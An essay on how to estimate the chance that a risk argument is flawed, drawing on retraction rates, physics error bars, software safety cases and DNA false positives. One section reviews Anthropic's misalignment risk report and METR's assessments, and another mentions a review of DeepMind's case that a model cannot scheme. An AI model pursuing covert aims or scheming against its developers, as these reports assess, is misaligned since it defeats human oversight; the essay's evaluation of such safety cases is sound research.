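Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is the standard example of a failed theory. Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat to work out how long the planet had been cooling, and arrived at 20 to 40 million years. The true figure is about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. If a geologist left it out today, the failure would be in the model, because the theory now includes radioactive decay.

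Kelvin's model had a fault of its own, however. In 1895 the engineer John Perry objected that Kelvin had treated the Earth's interior as rigid. The Earth could be far older if its interior can carry heat by flowing, a process physicists already understood. Historians can therefore disagree about which part of Kelvin's argument failed, even though they now know the Earth's age.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is a clearer case of a failed model. Its designers at Los Alamos were expert physicists who knew that the stakes were high, but they predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant nuclear theory but had left out the break-up of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

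Calculations can also fail for much more mundane reasons. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because control software from Lockheed Martin used imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only when the routine searched extremely long lists. Analysts of extreme events have particular reason to worry about such bugs.

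### Retractions, drug doses and statistics

Ord and colleagues based a rough value of P(flawed) on how often journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. They cite Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007), who found a raw retraction rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one paper in 16,000, in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. Papers in leading journals receive more scrutiny, and Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if papers in every journal received as much.

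Of the retractions between 1982 and 2002, 62% were for honest mistakes, and some of the others were for misconduct. Counting only the honest mistakes would lower the adjusted range to between about 0.0006 and 0.006. Ord and colleagues regard the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because a journal retracts a paper only if somebody notices a problem and it is serious enough. They add that the hard sciences may have a lower error rate than more applied fields, so a biomedical figure may be too high for a physics report.

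Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk analysis, so they looked at drug errors in hospitals. Across several studies, error rates on drug charts ranged from 1.2% to 31% of administrations, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of the errors concerned the dose, so patients received a wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, even though such a mistake can be fatal. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they were many orders of magnitude better. They suggested a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. At that rate, an argument with 30 steps, like the one about strangelets at RHIC, would have a 3% chance of containing at least one mistake.

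Errors are even more common in published statistics. García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004) found that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use have found errors in around 88% of them.

None of these rates is a direct estimate of P(flawed), because retraction counts miss flaws that nobody has noticed, and counts of slips include many that leave the conclusion intact, such as a rounding error in the third decimal place of a safety report. The evidence makes it hard to defend a P(flawed) as low as one in a million for an ordinary published argument, but it is compatible with anything from about one in 1,000 to several per cent.

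### How often physicists' error bars are wrong

Measurements allow a more direct test. A physicist who measures the speed of light reports a value and a range of uncertainty, which implies a probability that the true value lies within the range. Later, better measurements show how often such ranges contained the true value.

Henrion and Fischhoff made this comparison in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002). Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside the 98% range, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside that range varied from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

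Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, used a much larger sample of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey compared the measurements of each quantity in pairs. For two results x₁ ± u₁ and x₂ ± u₂, the size of the disagreement is

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²),

which is the gap between the values in units of their combined uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed the bell-shaped Normal distribution, z would exceed 5 in only one pair in about 1.75 million.

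| Measurements | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Expected from a Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

The row for physical constants covers only seven quantities. One is Newton's gravitational constant, whose measurements are notoriously inconsistent, and large disagreements are less common when it is excluded. But scientists care a great deal about these constants, and Bailey found no sign that they state their uncertainties more accurately for more interesting quantities.

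If two measurements disagree by more than 5, at least one of the stated uncertainties is badly wrong. Suppose each measurement has the same independent chance of being at fault, and one fault is enough to produce a disagreement. A rate of 7.8% among pairs then implies that about 4% of single measurements are at fault. Mistakes that two laboratories share do not show up in this comparison, so the true rate could be higher.

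Very large errors were also not much rarer than large ones. Among the physical constants, z exceeded 10 in 2.9% of pairs, which is more than a third of the pairs in which it exceeded 5. Under a Normal distribution, z would exceed 10 in practically none of those pairs.

Some errors come from influences that nobody has thought of. For the first five years of the Large Electron–Positron Collider, physicists measuring the mass of the Z boson did not know that local trains were affecting their results. Current leaking from the railway flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and altered the magnetic field. The error was in their model, so checking the arithmetic would not have exposed it.

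A measurement that is wrong by five times its stated uncertainty can still be accurate to one part in a million, which is enough for nearly any use. The 4% figure is therefore not a general rate of useless arguments. It is more relevant to a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, because that is a claim about very rare outcomes, for which scientists' stated uncertainties were least reliable.

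The six national laboratories that most often take part in international comparisons disagreed far less than other laboratories over physical standards such as length and mass, but in chemical analysis they had large disagreements about as often as the others.

### What machine-checked proof changes

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

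Three in 722 is about 0.4%, or one in 240. This is a lower bound on the error rate, since it counts only errors found within a day. It covers only calculation errors, because pure mathematics does not require a model of the physical world. A single mistake invalidated all three papers, so anyone who had treated them as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance that all three would fail.

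Mathematicians can remove most of this doubt with a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated definitions and axioms by fixed rules. An invalid step caused by a wrong sign would not pass. If a checker has verified the whole calculation in a risk analysis, P(C) is practically 1, and

P(flawed) = 1 − P(T) × P(M | T).

In the earlier example, this lowers the chance of a flaw from 2.1% to 1.1%. Checking the calculation further cannot lower it below 1.1%.

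A machine-checked version of the Castle Bravo calculation would have confirmed that the reactions on the designers' list give 4 to 8 megatons, but the checker could not have found the reaction missing from the list. The Mars Climate Orbiter is an intermediate case. NASA's program and Lockheed Martin's might each have passed a separate check, because each could be consistent in its own units. Catching the mistake would have required a specification that covered both programs and stated the units for data sent from one to the other.

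### Adding a second argument

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt about theory and model. The conclusion loses its support only if both arguments are flawed, and the probability of that is

P(both flawed) = P(first flawed) × P(second flawed | first flawed).

If two arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues use this reasoning to answer the complaint that the situation is hopeless because every argument may be flawed. New arguments never remove the doubt completely, but they can make it small enough for the stakes. Ord and colleagues treat the three arguments about black holes at the LHC as a good example of how to do this.

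However, arguments for the same conclusion usually share assumptions. Suppose each argument still has a 1% chance of a flaw, but all of them rely on one assumption with a 0.2% chance of being false. The table compares this case with full independence.

| Number of arguments | Chance that all are flawed, if independent | Chance that all are flawed, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
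| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 484 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 |

A third argument that relies on the same assumption adds almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about that assumption. Testing the assumption would help more than adding any number of such arguments.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analysed this problem for safety-critical software. A leg is a separate line of argument. The claim was that a safety system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg was a series of tests that relied on an *oracle*, a means of telling whether each output was correct. The other was a formal proof that the system met its specification.

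Littlewood and Wright calculated how confident an expert should be if the system passed every test and the proof succeeded. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. If the legs were independent and each deserved 90% confidence, the second would cut the doubt to a tenth, but Littlewood and Wright warn against claims of that sort. A wrong specification would weaken both legs. The proof would be worth little, and the oracle would probably be wrong too, because engineers are likely to judge the outputs by the same mistaken idea of what the system should do.

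They also found that a second leg can lower confidence even if everything in it supports the claim. In an invented example, half of all such systems are safe, and there is a 10% chance that the specification is too lenient. If it is too lenient, every system passes the tests and the proof always succeeds. Otherwise, all safe systems and 1% of unsafe ones pass the tests, but engineers can complete the proof for only 30% of safe systems and no unsafe ones.

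Passing the tests raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 90%. A successful proof then lowers it to 79%. The proof is much easier when the specification is lenient, so its success raises the probability that the specification is lenient from 18% to 43%. A lenient specification also makes the tests worthless.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems. Philosophers have found related exceptions to the principle that more varied evidence gives stronger support. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the principle can fail no matter how likely the sources are to be unreliable.

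Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting a "red team" that tries to demonstrate a danger against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively. They think such methods could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. This is plausible for calculation errors but optimistic for errors in the theory or model, unless the teams also use different methods. Bailey found that physicists' measurements agree better when they are published close together in time, which suggests that laboratories share methods or steer towards the answers they expect.

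### A risk report that depends mainly on one argument

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publishes assessments of the risk that its systems will cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent several kinds of harm. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a claim about M because it concerns whether Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could occur.

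Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

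If they are right, the eight claims protect against error much less than their number suggests. The chance of a flaw is then close to the chance that the judgement about capabilities is wrong, and the first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The argument from limited capability also weakens as models become more capable.

The review is only partly an independent second argument, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A mistake in the evidence there could have misled them too. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although the published review has no redactions.

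METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, it accepted that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities and partly because of experience with earlier models. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research and development. The report's argument was inadequate, and METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because of more independent evidence that appeared later, including its own tests.

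METR had access to extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Doubts about the estimate of doubt

Estimating P(flawed) requires a second argument, which may also be flawed. Estimating the chance that the second argument is flawed requires a third, and so on without end.

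For a single extra level, the solution is to take an average. As *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) puts the principle, a probability must equal the expectation of the values it might have, weighted by the probability that each is correct. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the right figure is one in ten. The reader should use

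0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

or about 1.1%. Nearly all of this comes from the less favourable possibility. Doubt about a very low chance of a flaw therefore tends to raise it, just as doubt about a very low model estimate tends to raise the mixed estimate. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) goes further and argues that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to the representation of uncertainty.

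Averaging does not show that the levels ever end. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that people who make a judgement should allow for the chance that they reasoned badly, then for the chance of a mistake in that allowance, and so on. He thought that each correction lowers their confidence a little, and that an endless series would leave no belief at all. If every level multiplies confidence by 0.99, it falls to 37% after 100 levels and to 0.004% after 1,000.

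David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg, who study such infinite chains in *Fading Foundations* (2017), explain why this does not follow. Multiplying by 0.99 at every level assumes that a judgement must be wrong if the judgement above it is wrong. But a judgement can be right even if the assessment of it was mistaken, and the law of total probability has a second term for that case. Let *r* be the probability that a judgement is right and *r′* the probability that the judgement one level up is right. Then

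*r* = *a* × *r′* + *b* × (1 − *r′*),

where *a* is the chance that the lower judgement is right if the higher one is right, and *b* is the chance that it is right if the higher one is wrong. The table takes *a* as 0.99 and *b* as 0.5, and starts from a top judgement that is certainly right.

| Levels of doubt | Confidence without the second term | Confidence with the second term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
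| 2 | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.0% |

With the second term, confidence settles at *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*), which is 98.0%. The starting point hardly matters, since confidence after ten levels would be 98.0% even if the top judgement were certainly wrong. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) presents a similar conjecture for people who hold a range of probabilities and supports it with finite simulations.

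An endless series of doubts can therefore still leave a definite level of confidence, though not necessarily a high one. The level is 91% if *b* is 0.1, and zero if *b* is zero, as in Hume's version. The values of *a* and *b* are also estimates open to question.

Ord and colleagues took one step in such a series when they allowed for a 90% chance that readers should ignore their paper and accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. That lowered their own estimate from one in a million to about one in ten million. They concluded that even serious doubts about their method should not move an estimate by more than about a factor of ten. That limit holds for one such doubt, but several together can exceed it. A reader who keeps applying the same 90% doubt to each new figure gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, then 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, then 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is almost the report's estimate.

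The estimate returns to the report's number because this calculation uses that number whenever an argument fails. Most mistakes would not return the estimate to that number. For example, if Ord and colleagues were wrong to put the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000, the right figure might be one in 10,000 or one in 100. A reader who thinks these two equally likely should use their average, about one in 200, which makes the mixed estimate five times higher than before.

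### Why AI decompositions have no error rate

To measure an error rate, researchers need a large set of similar arguments and a way to tell later which were wrong. Physicists have measured the same constants dozens of times, and mathematicians can recheck a proof. Even probabilities below one in a million can be reliable under the right conditions. Ord and colleagues cite the remark that nobody could run a lottery otherwise, and lottery operators can compare their odds with the results of many draws.

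Decomposition-based estimates of AI catastrophe meet neither condition. Few exist, and they concern an event that would happen at most once. If no catastrophe occurs by the given date, that will not show which estimates were good, because survival is likely whether the true probability was 10% or one in a million. If one occurs, there may be nobody left to compare the estimates. Outside reviews such as METR's do not solve this problem, because reviewers can judge the evidence for a low risk but cannot observe the risk itself.

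Ord and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for other hazards. If an analysis also predicts smaller and more common disasters, people can compare those predictions with experience. Some steps in an AI decomposition concern events that people can observe within a few years, such as whether developers build a certain kind of system. A forecaster's record on these steps is useful evidence about the numbers assigned to them, but much weaker evidence that the list of steps is complete, as an adequate model requires.

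Error rates are easiest to obtain for calculations, but calculation errors matter least in a decomposition because anyone can check the product of six probabilities in a minute. Nearly all the chance of a flaw lies in the theory and the model. The historical evidence there consists mostly of individual cases, such as Kelvin's and Castle Bravo, with no count of the comparable arguments that succeeded, so analysts have to set P(flawed) by judgement. The record of physical constants is a reason not to set it very low. Physicists badly misjudged their uncertainty about 4% of the time even with good instruments and many repeated measurements, both of which forecasters of AI catastrophe lack.

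## Choosing the fallback

Ord and colleagues call the fallback the most difficult part of the formula to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. In their example, the reported risk is one in a billion and the chance that the report is flawed is one in a thousand. A fallback of one in a million then gives a mixed estimate of two in a billion. A fallback of one half gives one in 2,000, which is 250,000 times higher.

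### Why "flawed" predicts nothing

A scientific theory implies probabilities for what will happen. "The argument is flawed" does not, because an argument can be flawed in many ways with different consequences. Some flaws in a collider report would leave a disaster as unlikely as before, while others would make it much more likely. The fallback is an average over such cases:

P(X | flawed) = P(X | flaw 1) × P(flaw 1 | flawed) + P(X | flaw 2) × P(flaw 2 | flawed) + …

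where the flaws on the list do not overlap and cover every possibility. Suppose nine flaws in ten are slips that leave the probability of disaster at one in a million, and the tenth is a missing physical process that raises it to one in a hundred. The fallback is then about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the missing process.

An analyst can do this only for flaws someone can describe, so the list also needs an entry for flaws nobody has thought of. Philosophers of science add a similar entry to their lists of theories. This *catch-all hypothesis* is the claim that none of the theories under consideration is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony argued in 1970 that scientists should leave room for the catch-all but not give it a numerical probability.

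Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, define a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to possible observations. The catch-all is awkward because it is just the set of all hypotheses that no existing theory produces, so it gives no such probabilities. Both its own probability and the probability of an event if it is true are therefore unknown. The first corresponds to the chance of a flaw, and the second corresponds to the fallback.

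Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a careless one, so if she first thought the two equally likely, she should now think carelessness about three million times more likely. But five positives are very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated.

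Suppose she had reserved 1% for the catch-all at the start and divided the rest equally between her two hypotheses. Her credence that the kitchen is careless would now depend almost entirely on how probable five positives are under the catch-all. It would be practically 100% if they are impossible and 1.6% if they are certain. The catch-all is only the claim that neither of her hypotheses is true, which doesn't determine how probable five positives are.

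She makes progress by replacing part of the catch-all with the specific hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she gives this hypothesis the same initial credence as the other two, it becomes 3,125 times as probable as the careless-kitchen hypothesis. She keeps a smaller catch-all for whatever else she has missed.

Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend leaving the remaining catch-all without a number and comparing only the hypotheses on the list. They accept that the inspector's probabilities then hold only on the assumption that one of those hypotheses is true. Their method may have another drawback. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that it loses a standard guarantee that a learner's predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis, and proposes a version that restores it.

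For a risk estimate, their advice amounts to reporting only P(X | sound). That is honest, but anyone deciding whether to run an experiment needs P(X), and so needs a fallback from somewhere else.

### The credence held before the argument

Alexander's fallback is what he would have believed without the argument. In his election example this is 50%, so doubt about the forecasters' model moves him a long way from their figure. He contrasts this with a lottery with a billion players, in which a simple model gives one player, Bob, a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The model could be wrong because someone may have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. The fallback is therefore also one in a billion, and mixing it in does not change the estimate.

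The reported number is equally extreme in the election and lottery examples, but only the election model changed Alexander's credence. If he distrusts that model, he should move part of the way back to his earlier credence.

The lottery example assumes exactly one winner. The billion players' chances then add up to 1, and if nothing distinguishes Bob, his chance is one in a billion however the draw works. Alexander mentions a "particularly devious objection", in which the lottery commissioner declares everyone a winner and splits the jackpot. If the simple model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and this happens in one in a million of those cases, Bob's chance of winning doubles. A catastrophe such as the destruction of the Earth is not one of a billion equally likely outcomes, so a very low fallback for it needs some other justification.

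Going back to an earlier credence ignores any information that a flawed argument provides about X. Many flawed arguments provide some, because their correct parts are still evidence. The flaw itself can also be evidence of greater danger. The Castle Bravo explosion was so large because of a reaction that the designers had left out of their calculation. Someone who had learned only that a source of energy was missing should have expected a bigger explosion, whatever they believed before seeing the calculation.

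A person may also have no earlier credence to use as a fallback. Hardly anyone had an opinion about black holes at colliders until physicists suggested that the LHC might make them. The relevant credence is the one a person would have after hearing the reason for concern but before hearing the reassurance. Many people heard both at once, so they have to imagine what they would have thought after hearing only the reason for concern.

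### Base rates and the choice of reference class

The fallback can be a base rate drawn from past cases. Alexander notes that 50% is not quite right for his election, because incumbents in the US Congress win about 90% of the time. That base rate lowers the fallback probability of the incumbent's defeat from 50% to about 10%. With a 1% chance that the model is flawed, the mixed estimate falls from one in 200 to about one in 1,000.

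A base rate is hard to choose because every event belongs to many reference classes. The same candidate may count as an incumbent, an incumbent in a recession, or an incumbent who is behind in the polls, and each group has a different record of winning. Wenmackers and Romeijn allow base rates as a source of initial probabilities, but note this problem.

Choosing a reference class is harder for an event that has never happened, since its frequency is zero in every class. One common estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without the event, but it doesn't specify which class of trials to count. The probability is about 2% if the class is 50 large accelerators and about one in a million if it is a million physics experiments.

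The reference class for the fallback, P(X | flawed), must also be limited to experiments whose safety arguments were wrong. The frequency of disasters among all experiments is a guide to P(X) instead. Experiments with flawed safety arguments are few. If there were five, and none ended in disaster, Laplace's rule would give a fallback of one in seven. That figure is so high because five is a small number, and we can learn almost nothing about the danger from it.

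Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, place base rates near the bottom of a scale of evidence. The scale starts with systems that engineers can test directly, followed by systems they can test only in part, and then new designs of a familiar kind, such as the next model in a series. For systems unlike anything before them, the only evidence is analogies, the base rates of comparable transitions and theoretical arguments, which the paper describes as "weak and contested chains, but not absent". Nobody can check the answer against experience, so reviewers have to judge the quality of the reasoning. The paper recommends introducing such systems gradually, so that better evidence is available before the larger decisions.

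### Equal division among the possibilities

Someone with no relevant evidence might give every possibility the same probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. It works for a lottery because the tickets provide an obvious way to count the possibilities.

The fallback for a collider depends on how the possibilities are listed. If they are "disaster" and "no disaster", the fallback is 50%. If they are vacuum decay, strangelets, black holes and no disaster, it is 75%. Dividing "no disaster" into more detailed outcomes would lower it. Similarly, if the food inspector has two hypotheses, equal division gives each a probability of one half. If she then thinks of contaminated strips as a third, each gets one third, although she has learned nothing new about the kitchen. In general, adding a hypothesis to a list of N lowers each share from 1/N to 1/(N + 1).

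Averaging over the possible values of the fallback does not settle which value to use, because the average depends on seemingly neutral choices of scale and range. Suppose the fallback could be anything from one in a billion (10⁻⁹) to 1. If all values in that range are equally likely, the average is about 50%. If each tenfold range is equally likely, so that the fallback is as likely to be between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1, the average is about 5%. Extending the range down to 10⁻¹⁸ in the second case lowers the average to 2.4%.

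### The worst case

A cautious analyst can avoid these choices by setting the fallback to 1. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked out what this implies.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) discusses the licensing of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The original requirement was that its main software-based protection system should fail at most once in every 10,000 times the reactor needed it. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident in the claim of one in 10,000 could treat the claim of one in 1,000 as true.

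Bishop and colleagues asked when such reasoning is justified. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the probability of failure is at most *y*, and is unwilling to say anything more. In the worst case, the probability of failure is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and the system always fails if the claim is false. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with a model estimate of *y*, a chance *x* of a flaw, and a fallback of 1.

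Under this bound, an expert who claims a failure probability of one in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in that claim to treat one in 1,000 as certain. Since *x* and *y* play the same role, an expert with 1% doubt can never get the bound below 1%, however small the claimed probability. Bishop and colleagues conclude that the bound is too conservative to be useful if it is based on prior beliefs alone.

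Bishop and colleagues calculated the highest failure probability that is still compatible with the expert's stated beliefs after a run of successes. This probability falls quickly once the system has worked a few times, because a system that always failed could not have worked even once. The table is for an expert who is initially 99% confident that the system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. In the last column, the expert is also 90% confident that the system has no faults.

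| Demands without a failure | Worst-case probability of failure | The same, with 90% belief in no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.085% | 0.040% |
| 50 | 0.057% | 0.012% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.003% |

The middle column never falls below 0.05%, the original claim of one in 2,000, because the worst case assumes that the system is no better than the expert claimed, and no number of successes can rule that out. An expert who thinks the system may be perfect can give a lower figure.

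Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to aircraft in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). They split the probability of failure into a fault-free case, in which the software cannot fail, and a faulty case. If regulators are 99% confident that the software has no faults, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail, however many flights the fleet makes. For the faulty case, they use the worst distribution compatible with the flights completed so far. About a thousand test flights can support a prediction for the first six months with a few aircraft, but not for the hundreds of millions of flights that a fleet may make. The flights in those six months then provide evidence for the next six.

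Nobody can do this for a disaster that would happen at the first attempt or not at all. Before the first attempt, only the top row of the table applies.

"Worst case" also needs careful definition, because it may differ from one question to another. Bishop and colleagues warn that the assumptions giving the highest probability of failure on the next demand do not give the lowest probability of surviving many demands. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which concerns self-driving vehicles, shows that naive attempts to be conservative can produce over-optimistic results.

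Engineers disagree about whether a useless bound is a fault in the method. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) discusses a case in which the guaranteed value is zero. It calls complaints that this is too conservative misguided, because the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. This is right about what the evidence can guarantee, but a decision-maker often needs a best estimate and should not mistake the guarantee for one.

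Recent work on AI safety cases makes a similar worst-case assumption but calculates with different rules. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* combines confidence in the parts of an argument either by multiplying the confidences or by adding up the doubts. Both rules count the conclusion as false if any part fails. For one fragment with seven parts, each part needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. If the conclusion of such an argument were that the probability of serious harm is at most 1%, the bound from Bishop and colleagues would be

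0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005 = 5.95%,

most of which comes from doubt about the argument.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the method used for that fragment, connects the two lines of work. It proposes combining confidence that a system has no faults with the conservative calculations described above. AI developers do not always supply that confidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme (secretly pursue its own aims). The review found no analysis of how much confidence the claims needed. The reviewers did not attempt one because the argument still had unanswered objections.

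### An interval instead of a number

The mixed estimate is lowest if the fallback is 0 and highest if it is 1. Reporting both results avoids having to choose between them. Statisticians use a version of this called *ε-contamination*, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964 to study data that mostly follow a model but include some errors. A share 1 − ε of the probability follows the model, and the remaining ε can follow any distribution whatever. If the model estimate is *p*, the mixed estimate lies between

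(1 − ε)*p* and (1 − ε)*p* + ε.

With *p* = 5% and ε = 0.3, the interval runs from 3.5% to 33.5%. The upper end is the bound from Bishop and colleagues, with ε in place of *x* and *p* in place of *y*.

The width of the interval is always ε, so a lower model estimate does not make it narrower. For the one-in-a-billion report, the interval runs from about one in a billion to about one in a thousand. If the largest acceptable risk is one in a million, this interval does not show whether the risk is acceptable. Taking the midpoint amounts to choosing a fallback of 50% without justifying it. In the first example, the midpoint is 18.5%, the same as the mixed estimate for that fallback.

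An analyst can narrow the interval by setting limits on the fallback. If there are good reasons to think the fallback is between 1% and 20%, the same inputs give a mixed estimate between 3.8% and 9.5%. Two limits are easier to defend than one exact value, and the resulting range shows whether the decision depends on the choice. The collider test that Ord and colleagues proposed instead starts from an acceptable risk and finds the highest fallback compatible with it.

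An interval can still look more cautious than it is, because calculating it assumes that ε is known. If ε could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the interval in the first example becomes 2.5% to 52.5%.

### DNA matches, where the errors are measurable

Forensic laboratories can measure what happens when their procedures fail. When an analyst reports that a suspect's DNA matches DNA from a crime scene, the court often hears a *random match probability*, the chance that an unrelated person would have the same profile. This may be one in a billion. But a laboratory can also report a match by mistake, for instance after contaminating a sample or mixing up two tubes.

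Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, combined the two. Let *r* be the random match probability and *f* the probability that the laboratory would report a match between two samples that do not match. If the suspect is not the source of the DNA, the probability of a reported match is

*r* + *f* × (1 − *r*).

This has the same form as *x* + *y* − *xy*. A fallback of 1 is correct and not just cautious, because a false positive is by definition a reported match. If *f* also covered laboratory errors that hide a true match, the fallback would have to be lower.

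If *r* is one in a billion and *f* is one in a thousand, the result is almost exactly one in a thousand. A more detailed DNA profile that lowers *r* to one in a trillion hardly changes the result.

The effect on a verdict can be large. Suppose the other evidence gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that the suspect is the source, and the laboratory would certainly report a match if the suspect were the source.

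| Probability of a false positive | Probability that the suspect is the source, after a reported match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |

Such errors have sent people to prison. An Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape in 1993, although 11 witnesses said he had been in another state. The prosecution's evidence included a DNA match. Later tests cleared him. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the attacker's and had misread the mixture.

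Later studies have measured laboratory errors more directly. Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak (2014), in *Error rates in forensic DNA analysis*, examined the records of the Netherlands Forensic Institute for 2008–2012. Contamination and human error were the most common causes of failure in the laboratory process. Staff caught most of the known contamination before issuing a report but found a few crucial errors only afterwards.

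Error rates can be far higher for difficult samples. In a 2013 exercise by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 108 laboratories analysed data from the same mixture of several people's DNA, and 74 of them (69%) included a person who had not contributed to it. The organisers had designed the sample to be hard, so this is not the error rate for ordinary casework.

These results raise the reference-class problem again, even with plenty of data, because a clean sample from one person and a mixture from several belong to different classes. Kloosterman and colleagues argue that a laboratory's average error rate is irrelevant to a particular case, and that a court needs the probability of an undetected error in that case. Their claim is too strong if nothing distinguishes the case from the others, because the average is then the best available starting point. DNA analysts can estimate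 this average by sending laboratories samples whose origin is known.

### Climate projections and the "big surprise"

Climate scientists have a less complete way to allow for flawed models. They run many climate models and look at the spread of results. The models share some assumptions and leave out some of the same processes, so the true outcome could lie outside the spread more often than the models' results imply.

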